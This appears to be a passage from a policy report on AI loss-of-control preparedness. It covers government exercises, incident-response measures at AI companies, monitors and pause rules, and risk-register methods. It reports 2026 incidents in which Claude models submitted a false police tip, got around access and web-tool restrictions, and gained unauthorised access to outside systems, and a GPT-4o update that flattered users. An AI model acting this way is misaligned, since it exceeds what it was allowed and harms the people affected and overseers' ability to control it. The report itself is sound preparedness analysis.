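Proposals for government preparedness predate these exercises. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) used loss of control as one of three scenarios for examining how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats. So when a later paper calls for something that RAND's players also wanted, the idea may have come from elsewhere.

IST's work has the clearest connection. Members of its working group suspected that AI companies and researchers were discussing the details of loss of control while policymakers barely knew what it was. IST held two table-top exercises to test this and found a "very real knowledge and perception gap", according to Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Their paper offers policymakers a scale of warning levels, based on where seven worrying kinds of behaviour, such as deception and unauthorised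 acquisition of resources, have appeared:

- Level 0: nowhere.
- Level 1: only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: in isolated incidents in real use, or in several research findings that point to the same behaviour.
- Level 3: in several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern.
- Level 4: in widespread incidents, with signs such as measurable harm or deliberate concealment.
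- Level 5: control has broken down, corrections do not work, and the harm is on a large scale.

With the scale, players in IST's simulation could have usefully asked what level their incident had reached. A model copying itself would, by itself, be level 1 in a laboratory test but level 2 at a customer's office. Robot Insurgency is at level 5 by its second turn. The scale does not determine what officials should do at each level, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave specific countermeasures to later publications.

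Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They urged AI developers to write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. RAND published the paper in July 2025, three months before the report on Robot Insurgency.

A year later, the officials in the FlowGPT exercises had the same problem. Shamir and colleagues report that, without agreed triggers, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. This supports the earlier finding, since observers saw the delay in three countries. The evidence is not fully independent, however, because two of the four people who wrote up the exercises had also worked on the 2025 paper and may have been looking for the problem.

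*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) contains the most detailed response plan so far. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, the government would escalate from closer monitoring and isolation to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, the power supply. If control is lost by accident, for example because many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit-breakers would trigger, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too quickly.

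Several of Gruetzemacher's proposals match what RAND's players wanted. Some players thought off switches would have to be physically built into robots, and Gruetzemacher suggests hardware that stops a robot unless it regularly receives an encrypted permission from a system under human control. The players also wanted backups for critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher wants more resilient supplies of food, medicine and power, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the country can survive it.

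There is no sign that these ideas came from the exercises. Gruetzemacher does not cite the report on Robot Insurgency, but does cite several RAND papers, including one by Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues that argues for planning the response to a loss of control. The ideas could still have spread through conversation, since Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper on pulse weapons.

Gruetzemacher's plan also leaves out detection and verification, which were the players' main problem. It begins once somebody knows that an AI system is out of control and whether it is resisting. RAND's players did not know that an AI system was out of control until the second turn, and they wanted better ways to tell an accident from an intentional attack. Gruetzemacher acknowledges both gaps and adds that the plan does not discuss international coordination, although no single country could contain a widely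 distributed AI without it.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The Chinese government therefore already treats such an incident as a possible national emergency, which may give American officials a basis for setting up the back channel that all four groups wanted.

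Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 under which the Department of Energy might have to evaluate the risk of losing control of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take the bill as evidence that policymakers now consider the risk real. It came out a few weeks before RAND's report, so the published findings cannot have prompted it. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is broad and includes an AI system that operates beyond its intended scope. This could cover anything from the Robot Insurgency to a customer-service chatbot that starts giving legal advice, so officials would still have to decide which cases are serious enough to alert the president.

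## What the leading AI companies rehearse, and what went wrong in 2026

RAND's players wanted to shut down dangerous machines with the help of the companies that make and run them. Those companies keep most of their rehearsals private. OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA joined CISA's exercise in 2024, but it concerned a fictional company's spam filter and chat model. Public information about exercises on the developers' own models is limited to one survey question, one news story and a small amount of material in the companies' safety policies. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed real failures that planners can check their scenarios against.

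### One survey question

The survey question comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, has outside experts grade nine leading AI companies on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai returned the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

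The Institute asked which of five emergency measures each company had in place:

- the ability to return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, with a successful test in the past 12 months
- the ability to tighten safeguards or switch off particular functions, such as web browsing, worldwide, also with a successful test in the past 12 months
- at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the past 12 months
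- a written emergency plan for AI safety incidents, with a threshold that triggers it, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- a 24-hour communication protocol and government contacts for particular areas of risk, such as biology or cyberattacks.

Z.ai ticked all five and is the only company that told the Institute it had held a live drill. It did not say what failed in the drill, who took part or what they learned. Z.ai has no published safety framework, and the Institute's reviewers gave it a D− overall and an F for risk assessment. The Institute did credit it with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", but a company that is good at withdrawing faulty models could well still fail to detect the faults beforehand.

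OpenAI chose "Other" and described its arrangements in its own words, which partly match the Institute's list.

| Measure | Z.ai | OpenAI's written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback within 12 hours | Ticked | Can roll back models worldwide and did so in 2025; gives no time limit and does not mention internal use |
| Restricting functions | Ticked | Can restrict tool use and other functions; does not mention a test |
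| Live drill | Ticked | Not mentioned |
| Written emergency plan | Ticked | Has formal plans covering AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations |
| Government contacts | Ticked | Not mentioned |

Anthropic also chose "Other", but only referred the Institute to its safety policy, compliance framework and transparency web pages. The published results contain no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta. The Institute had told companies they could skip any difficult or inconvenient question.

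A company may have run a drill even if it left the box unticked. OpenAI left boxes unticked for measures that it then partly described, and a company's lawyers may prefer describing a measure in a paragraph to ticking a box that commits the company to "within 12 hours". The list also has no box for table-top exercises, so a company that talked through a model failure every month, without ever switching anything off, would have had no box to tick.

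### Planning for the politics

OpenAI's teams talk through possible scenarios in what the company calls "preparedness exercises", a spokesperson told Curi (2026) for an October Axios story, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. The spokesperson added that OpenAI does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

That description fits a table-top exercise well, but it leaves out what the scenarios are about, how often the teams meet and whether OpenAI has ever changed anything as a result.

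In the rest of the story, Curi reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working out how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. The planning includes looking for worst cases, but is mostly about how to educate members of Congress quickly. The planners assume that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI, and the executives want to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to 12 months.

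How the model failed matters much less in this kind of planning, because the scenario begins after the damage. Curi mentions two possible causes: a swarm of agents that escapes from a company's test environment, or a criminal who finds a new use for a public model. A company's lobbyists might prepare for both in much the same way, but its engineers would need different plans. They would have to find and stop their own agents in the first case, and find one customer among millions in the second. If the criminal had downloaded the model, the engineers might not be able to shut it off.

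A company could therefore be ready for a congressional hearing without knowing whether its staff would notice an escape. Political planning is reasonable for a business that a new law could shut down, but the company can also rehearse the technical failure. OpenAI's spokesperson may have meant separate exercises that do this.

### What the safety policies promise

A public commitment to hold exercises would be better evidence than a press statement, and it would most naturally appear in a company's frontier safety policy. These policies describe how a developer will test its most advanced models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies and identifies nine common elements. These include capability thresholds, protection against model theft,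 conditions for halting a model's release, and oversight, but not exercises or drills.

METR lists only what the policies have in common, so a single company may promise more. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the version in the comparison, included a promise to run exercises for incident scenarios. Anthropic has since moved to version 3.0, and Google DeepMind and Meta have also revised their policies, so the comparison does not show their current wording. A promise to hold exercises also would not show whether the company held them or what they found.

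The policies do give planners a good subject for an exercise, the decision to halt a release. Nine of the 12 policies in METR's comparison set conditions for doing so. However, the Future of Life Institute reports that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Nobody can know how such a condition will work until people try to apply it. In an invented exercise, tests might show on Monday that a new model has crossed a danger threshold. On Tuesday, the executives hear a rumour that a rival will release a similar model on Thursday. They would have to decide how much evidence about the rival they need, and who may halt the release while they look for it.

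Some companies have not settled who can halt a deployment. The Institute finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could do so independently of the executives. It also wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. A table-top exercise would at least show whether participants agree on who can halt a deployment.

### The model that flattered its users

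There is no public record of whether OpenAI or Anthropic had rehearsed failures like the ones they later had. Outsiders can therefore compare those failures with an exercise only in hindsight. Such a comparison can suggest what a useful scenario would contain, but it isn't evidence that either company neglected to prepare.

In 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made its GPT-4o model overly flattering or agreeable, and it returned users to an earlier version. OpenAI cites this in the survey as a successful use of its rollback mechanism. Because the rollback affected real users, it is better evidence that OpenAI can withdraw a model than most drills could provide.

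But the withdrawal was the last step, and a table-top exercise would be most useful for the steps before it. Users who enjoy the praise may even rate a flattering model more highly than the old one. An invented sequence could leave the players to notice the problem themselves:

- Monday: the update goes out, and average user ratings rise by 3%.
- Tuesday: people post screenshots in which the model admires obviously bad business plans.
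- Wednesday: a user writes that the model praised her for stopping her medication.
- Wednesday evening: an engineer points out that the old version has a security flaw that the update fixed.

The facilitator can ask after each message whether this is an incident yet. A company with written thresholds would learn whether flattery meets any of them. A threshold based on break-ins or dangerous capabilities would probably not cover it, even on Wednesday, when a person might be in danger. The exercise includes the evening message because rollbacks have drawbacks in practice, and players who know of none will choose a rollback at once.

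### A false tip and 81 days

Anthropic's false police tip was a smaller failure, but the company took much longer to deal with it. On 18 July 2026, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled it in, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the site did not describe the killer.

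Anthropic had told its Claude model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The company had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's call came 81 days after the tip.

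An exercise that opens with the report of a problem would leave out those 81 days. To rehearse the delay, the planner has to start on an ordinary working day when nobody has reported a problem. The facilitator might say, "Three weeks ago, one of your test agents did something on a public website that you would not have allowed. How would you know?"

### Searching 481 million transcripts

A common answer would be "We would search the logs", which can involve a lot of work, as Anthropic found in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access to the real internet.

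Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what a model did, and found three of the cases. It chose this method partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which it did on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review the flagged transcripts.

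The fourth case would make a good inject. Players who have just agreed on a public statement about three incidents learn that someone has found an unsearched batch of records. They must either correct the statement now, with one more case, or wait until they have searched everything and risk a longer silence. Neither choice is clearly wrong, but players who have discussed it beforehand might word the first statement more cautiously. Anthropic published the fourth case on 9 September, after the wider search.

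Anthropic has also added a safeguard that runs during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts events into categories, which watches for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly gets onto the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This suits the hacking tests well, but it probably would not have stopped the police tip, because that test deliberately gave the model web access and using a form is not an escape attempt. An exercise limited to incidents that the players' newest safeguard can catch would make them look better prepared than they are.

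### Who takes the alert seriously

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that when a monitor alerts OpenAI staff that an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Responders who are unsure must therefore pause the agent, whereas the insurer with the absent head of claims would have left its model running.

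The rule still depends on people, and an exercise could test that. Suppose three alerts arrive together at 3 a.m. and the one person on duty needs 20 minutes to check each. That person clears the first in time, but not the second, which takes until minute 40, or the third, which takes until minute 60. Under the rule, two of the three agents must stop, whether or not anything is wrong with them. If one is halfway through a job that a large customer is waiting for, the player on duty may be tempted to give it ten more minutes. If nobody answers the page, the rule does not help unless something stops the agent automatically.

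OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI has already studied that breach, so its monitoring should do well on it. The claim also covers only the alert. A table-top exercise could test the response by giving responders the same early signs, mixed with a dozen harmless ones, to see whether they would have used the extra day.

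People's response to an alert also depends on what they count as serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that disclosed the tip, covers four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it should not have, got around restrictions on data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged these much less severe for alignment and security than the earlier break-ins, and said the real-world impact was minimal.

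That seems a fair judgement of the model's danger, but the Philadelphia police spoke of victims and grieving families. A severity scale that measures how far a model has escaped control would put a false tip near the bottom, where it might wait in a queue for weeks. An exercise can reveal this if players rate the incident twice, once after reading the transcript and again after hearing from someone who plays the detective. A large difference between the ratings would mean the scale leaves out the people affected.

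### Whom to call

Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved in the cases and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Philadelphia's police spoke publicly about their case on the day the report came out, two days after they first heard of it.

Emergency contacts for catastrophic risks would not have helped much. The Future of Life Institute asks companies about contacts for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but a company could have all of these and still not know how to reach the people who read tips in Philadelphia. Written policies may not help either. OpenAI told the Institute that it has no written requirement to notify outside bodies when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for acceptable risk. Google DeepMind says in its policy that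 it aims to tell governments about a model that poses a serious, unaddressed risk to public safety. Both statements concern very dangerous models, while this incident involved a web form.

Some laws now require developers to report serious AI incidents, but a false tip in a spam folder might not qualify, leaving the company to decide whether to report it. Players could receive a fictional list of 300 forms that a test agent submitted over the summer. Most are searches and newsletter sign-ups, but the list also includes a complaint to a landlord, a request for a medical appointment and the false tip. A lawyer in the exercise wants to check all 300, which will take three weeks, before anyone contacts the police.

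The obvious answer is to call the police that afternoon and keep checking. That may be harder in a real company, where the first call makes the incident public and people will ask how many others there are. CISA's method of keeping some players out of the room would work here too. The person playing the police officer would hear about the tip only when the company calls and would probably first ask when it arrived, so the other players would have to say how long they had known.

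### Switching off the internet

In response to the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as Bot Mutiny reports. This is easier than withdrawing a product, since no customers lose anything. But any test that needs the real web has to wait or run on a copy, and a company about to release a model may badly want the results.

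An exercise could usefully start from the suspension and ask how it ends. Someone has to decide what "reliably" means. The players might propose planting 50 forbidden form submissions in the test records and turning the internet back on if the monitor catches every one. That sounds strict, but a monitor that misses one submission in 20 would still pass with a probability of

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077, or about 8%.

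A monitor that misses one case in 100 would have about a 5% chance of passing a test with 300 planted cases, since it would have to catch all of them (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The table-top exercise can reveal that nobody has set a standard for restarting, but the engineers have to run the test to find out whether the monitor meets one. The planted cases need to include kinds of behaviour that nobody has yet seen on a real website.

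## How exercise findings enter a risk assessment

When a company learns from an exercise that it has no standard for restarting a system, it usually records this in an after-action report. But decisions about buying, releasing or extending an AI system tend to rest on the risk register, which lists a rating, a safeguard and an owner for each of the organisation's risks. If the finding is not added to the register, the people who make those decisions will keep using the old ratings.

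*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) includes a risk table for a clinical AI system. The table is useful for showing how a finding changes a rating. In the example, a scanner produces images of a cancer patient, a model marks possible tumours, and physicians interpret the result and decide on treatment. The ratings are the authors' own judgements, chosen to show the method.

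### From a remark to a changed decision

A hypothetical hospital uses such a model and wants to save time by letting physicians look only briefly at scans on which the model marks nothing. Before it changes the procedure, six staff members hold a table-top exercise. The facilitator reads out an inject in which a patient whose scan the model passed as clear in March returns in September with a tumour, and the tumour is visible in the March images to anyone who looks carefully.

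The facilitator asks who could have found the mistake in those six months. The physicist assumes the physicians would have, and the physicians assume the physicist's monthly quality check would have. The physicist explains that this check only confirms that the software is running.

The finding could then reach a decision like this:

1. Observation: the note-taker writes, "Nobody could name a check that would find a missed tumour before the patient became ill."
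2. Failure mode: the physicist and a physician turn the note into a specific way of failing. The model misses a tumour, and the physician's report repeats the omission.
3. Register entry: the risk manager finds an old entry called "AI software error", which is too broad to rate, and replaces it.
4. Rating: a small group from several professions judges how often the failure happens, how much harm it does and how hard it is to detect.
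5. Safeguard: a second physician will read every scan without seeing the model's marks.
6. Owner: the head of nuclear medicine takes responsibility for the risk and has until 1 June to introduce the second reading.
7. Retest: in September, a colleague slips old scans with known tumours into the normal workload and counts how many the second reader finds.

The decision that changes is the one about the brief look. The hospital keeps full readings at least until the retest.

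Findings are most easily lost when people turn observations into failure modes. A note-taker might write "communication between physics and medicine was poor", which may be true, but nobody could rate it or test whether the problem had stopped. The original note is still worth keeping because the people who translate it may get it wrong.

The risk owner also needs more authority than the person who carries out the correction. A physicist can organise the second reading, but only the head of department can free up the physicians' time for it, or stop using the model if the retest goes badly.

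### Three ratings and their product

For the rating, Mercolli and colleagues use failure mode and effects analysis, in a version that medical physicists developed for radiotherapy. A team gives each failure mode a score:

risk priority number = occurrence × severity × difficulty of detection

The occurrence, severity and detection ratings each run from 1 to 10. An occurrence rating of 1 means the failure happens in fewer than 0.01% of cases, and a 10 means it happens in more than 5%. A severity rating of 1 means the failure has no effect, and a 10 means it is catastrophic. A detection rating of 1 means staff almost always notice the failure, and a 10 means they notice it in at most 20% of cases.

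These are some of the published rows:

| What goes wrong | Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model output | Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong model output | Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong model output | Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Physician misinterprets the data | Human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Physician misinterprets the data | Faulty AI output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |

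A non-robust model copes badly with errors or unusual input. Mercolli and colleagues assumed they knew nothing about the model's robustness, certification or interpretability, so they treated it as unreliable. They kept occurrence at 3 because they expected ordinary data and no deliberate attack. Severity is 8 because a missed tumour can lead to the wrong treatment, and detection is 10 because the error may pass unnoticed. The product of these scores, 240, therefore partly reflects the team's lack of information, and the supplier might lower it by sharing test results, without changing the model.

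The exercise leaves this score where it was. What it adds is a better reason for the 10, since the staff have now looked for a check and found none. Only the safeguard can bring the score down. If the second reading lowers the detection rating to 4, the new score is

3 × 8 × 4 = 96.

The non-robust model then drops from first place in the table to below the two entries that scored 120, and the hospital would focus instead on how physicians interpret scans.

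Until the retest, however, the detection rating of 4 is only a forecast, and a less thorough check might not achieve it. Suppose the second physician read only one in ten of the scans that the model had passed as clear. Any particular missed tumour would then have at most a 10% chance of being found, which is still a 10 on the detection scale. The sample would be much better at showing that the model had got worse. If the model missed 20 tumours in a month and the second physician recognised every one in the sample, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The register should probably list a single missed tumour and a gradual decline as separate failure modes.

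The exercise also casts doubt on the last row of the table. Its detection rating of 2 implies that somebody would nearly always catch a physician's misreading caused by faulty AI output, but the staff have just said that nobody would. With a detection rating of 10, the row scores 6 × 10 × 10 = 600. Even with the second reading and a rating of 4, it would score 240, twice the published figure. A risk manager who updated only the row about the non-robust model would report that the risk had fallen by more than half, even though the exercise showed that the hospital had underestimated it.

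Mercolli and colleagues also use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the harm and works back to its causes. Where harm requires two failures, the diagram joins them with an "and", which counts as a safety feature. Here the patient comes to harm only if both the model and the physician miss the tumour. In an invented example, the model misses 5% of tumours and a physician working alone misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the share of tumours missed by both is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. But a physician who has already seen the model's clean result may look less carefully. If that physician overlooks 60% of the tumours that the model missed, the share missed by both is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%, six times as many. An exercise can reveal that physicians see the model's result first, though it won't measure the 60%.

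### Two risks that both score 240

Many people object to multiplying the ratings because they are ranks, and the gaps between ranks can differ in size. An occurrence rating of 10 is ten times a rating of 1, but it stands for a frequency at least 500 times as high (5% against 0.01%). Multiplying the ratings can therefore make very different risks look equal.

Eighteen combinations of ratings make 240, including the original 3 × 8 × 10 and its reverse, 10 × 8 × 3. In the reversed case, an occurrence rating of 10 means that the model fails in more than one case in 20, but a detection rating of 3 means that staff catch most of the failures. Everybody would know the tool is unreliable, and the hospital should repair or replace it. The model in the published table fails rarely, but nobody notices when it does, so the hospital needs a check. A manager can't tell from the score alone whether to pay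 for the check or for a repair or replacement.

The score also doesn't show which failure does more harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that each model reads 10,000 scans. If the unreliable model fails on 500 and staff catch 98% of the failures, ten get through. If the other model fails on five and staff catch one, four get through. Both failures have the same severity and score, but the one that sounds more sinister reaches fewer patients.

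Practitioners usually reply that the product is meant to sort a long list so that a team knows what to discuss first, not to measure risk, and that the discussion matters more than the number. Many teams also require attention for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product. Others replace the product with a table that converts the three ratings into a high, medium or low priority.

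This is a fair defence of a team that can see all three ratings. It works less well when a finance committee sorts a spreadsheet by the score and funds the top ten lines. The easiest protection is to keep all three ratings in the register, with a note of where each came from. An entry such as "Detection 10: exercise on 4 March, no check found" lets a later reader question the rating.

### What participants can and cannot rate

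An exercise helps with some of these ratings much more than others. It is probably best at finding missing safeguards, because the people who would operate a safeguard are in the room and can say whether it exists. (They may be wrong, so someone should confirm this afterwards.)

| What the assessment needs | What an exercise can add | What needs another source |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Consequences that the raters had overlooked | How badly a given error injures patients |
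| Detection | Whether a check exists, and whether its result reaches somebody who can act | How often people actually notice the error |
| Response time | The steps and approvals before anyone stops the system | How long the steps take in practice |
| Safeguards | Which ones are missing or have no owner | Whether a new one works |
| Occurrence | Almost nothing | Logs, tests and records of past incidents |

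Severity ratings often rise after an exercise because participants follow the consequences further than an engineer would alone. The hospital's staff might realise that if an update had made the model worse in March, they would have to re-read six months of scans. At 30 scans a day and 22 working days a month, that is 3,960 scans. A rating based on one missed tumour leaves out the work of re-reading them while new patients keep arriving.

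The formula omits response time, which can matter as much as the three ratings. A hospital exposes about 30 patients if it takes a day to withdraw a faulty model, and 660 if it takes a month. A risk register needs a column for response time, or a rule that slow responses raise the severity rating. Participants in a table-top exercise can only estimate how long they would need, and their estimates are likely to be too short, so a live drill gives better figures.

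Occurrence is different because the planner decided that the failure would happen. Participants who spend an afternoon discussing a missed tumour may learn about the hospital, but they don't learn how often the model misses tumours. They may even become worse at estimating this, since a vivid story makes an event seem more common. It would be sensible to rate occurrence before the exercise, or to have someone who wasn't there rate it from the test results. Very low ratings need a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a failure happens in fewer than 0.01% of cases, the hospital would need about 30,000 cases in a row without one.

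This gap in the evidence can change which risk ranks first. If the raters disagree by one point about the occurrence of the non-robust model, its score before the second reading ranges from 160 to 320, so it stays at the top of the published table. After the second reading, its score ranges from 64 to 128. The two failures that score 120 fall inside that range, so the hospital can't say which risk should come next without better figures on how often the model fails.

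Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, ran into the same problem with the leading AI companies. They identified many ways in which a company could lose control of an AI coding agent but declined to rank them, because estimates of likelihood and severity need operational data that no company publishes. They write that estimates from public documents alone "would give a false impression of quantitative grounding". Companies could do the ranking themselves, since they have the incident histories and know how much work their reviewers get through.

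### When no part has failed

Failure mode and effects analysis starts from parts or steps that fail. Carlucci and colleagues consider it less suited to harm caused by interactions between working parts. At the insurer with the storm claims, for example, the model could go on paying bad claims even though its supplier updated it as the contract allows, the fraud team reported odd claims through the usual channel, and the head of claims was on an approved holiday.

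Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems. It treats safety as a matter of control: people and programs give commands, receive information back, and cause harm when a command is wrong for the situation. Engineers use it in aviation, rail and car-making. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. The analysts list the losses that they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them.
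2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, with arrows for commands and for the information that comes back.
3. They look at every command and ask how it could become unsafe.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the insurer's command to suspend automatic payments, these might be:

| How the command becomes unsafe | Example at the insurer |
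|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The head of claims is on a flight, and nobody else has the authority |
| Someone gives it and it causes harm | Families with no roof wait weeks for money because there are too few assessors |
| It comes too late or in the wrong order | The fraud team's e-mail waits for a Monday meeting |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | Payments restart when the supplier reports a repair, before anyone has tested it |

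The four questions are useful mainly because they make people consider the less obvious cases. A team that thinks only of the missing command would appoint a deputy and stop there, but the deputy might then suspend payments promptly and leave thousands of families without money.

The loss scenarios already resemble exercise scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues studied an invented AI company whose agents write code for its own staff. One unsafe command is an order to stop an agent that comes after the agent has done damage. They give several possible causes, including a slow approval procedure and a warning that sits in a queue. For the slow procedure, a planner might require two approvals and make one of the approvers unreachable. For the delayed warning, the facilitator would hand over an alert timestamped three hours earlier. A company that rehearsed only the slow procedure could speed up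 its approvals and still stop the agent too late because the warning was delayed.

Some scenarios begin with an improvement. Carlucci and colleagues, using a related method, point out that when a company gives its staff a new model, the monitoring may still suit the old one. The agents may then behave in ways the monitoring does not recognise, even though no rule has changed and no alarm has sounded. An exercise could open with the announcement of the new model and leave the players to ask whether anyone has adjusted the monitoring.

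Exercise findings can also correct the diagram, because an analyst who works from written procedures will draw the organisation as its managers imagine it. In an exercise at the insurer, a payments clerk might mention that she can hold any transfer for 24 hours through the bank's website, and has done so twice. The analyst then needs to add her to the diagram as someone who can stop payments. Her ability to hold transfers may be the insurer's quickest safeguard, and the insurer has to decide whether to make it official or take it away.

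Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents for their diagram, and it has revealing blanks. They found four tasks for which the documents named nobody:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and sending regulators quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting the AI
- reporting incidents.

The documents named someone who could widen a model's use but nobody who could narrow it again. The companies may well have given someone that authority without saying so. During an exercise inside a company, a facilitator could find out in a few minutes by asking everyone, before any discussion, to write down who may pause the model. If six people give three different names, the facilitator should add a question mark to the diagram and a new entry to the register.

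STPA produces long lists without ranking the items by importance, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would draw a different diagram from the same documents. STPA also differs less from failure mode and effects analysis in practice than in theory, because Mercolli and colleagues apply the older method to a whole clinical process, including the people, and could list "the order to stop comes too late" as a failure.

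Some evidence suggests that the effort is worthwhile. In a Google pilot that Mylius cites, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a service. Google judged that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had been done earlier. This is Google's own estimate, made in hindsight, but two part-time engineers cost little compared with a major outage.

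Mylius also reports that some AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and exercises with experts as a way to identify risks, but describe no systematic method. An exercise on its own explores only what its planner thought of. An STPA diagram at least lets the planner see which commands nobody has rehearsed.

### What rules and standards ask for

None of the main American and European texts on AI risk requires a company to hold a table-top exercise, but most require or recommend things an exercise could test, such as a response plan or a named person in charge.

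| Text | Who it is for | Scenarios | Exercises or drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation, voluntarily | No specific request | None in the framework itself |
| EU code of practice | Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models that sign it | Required for each major risk | None |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models | None in the framework duty | None in the framework duty |
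| New York's RAISE Act | The same group | None | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same group | None | None |

NIST's 2023 framework is the only one of the five that an insurer or a hospital would normally use. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Among other things, NIST asks organisations to assign responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and to follow documented processes for incident response and recovery. An exercise is an obvious way to check whether they have done both. In its 2024 companion document on generative AI, NIST also suggests regularly rehearsing the response plans for AI from outside suppliers.

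The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the closest link to exercises because it requires scenarios. Companies that sign its safety chapter must identify "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models, and write scenarios for each one. They then model the risk from these scenarios and estimate how probable and severe the harm is. The estimate can be a number, a matrix or a word such as "moderate". If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment.

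The code's scenarios are material for analysts, and nobody has to act them out. But a company that has already written a scenario could turn it into an exercise in an afternoon by adding injects and choosing players. The results would fit the code's process reasonably well, since that process includes gathering information from sources such as expert panels and past incidents. However, the code's estimates have no separate rating for detection, so a finding that nobody would notice a failure would have to go into the estimate of probability or severity, where it is easier to overlook.

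A bad exercise result could also have legal consequences. Before release, a signatory to the code gives the EU's AI Office a report that justifies why the model's risks are acceptable, and it must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the justification. For example, the report might rely on the company's ability to withdraw the model within an hour, and an exercise might reveal that only two people can withdraw it and both work the same shift. The code does not list exercises among its examples of such grounds, but the company would find it hard to argue that the report needed no update.

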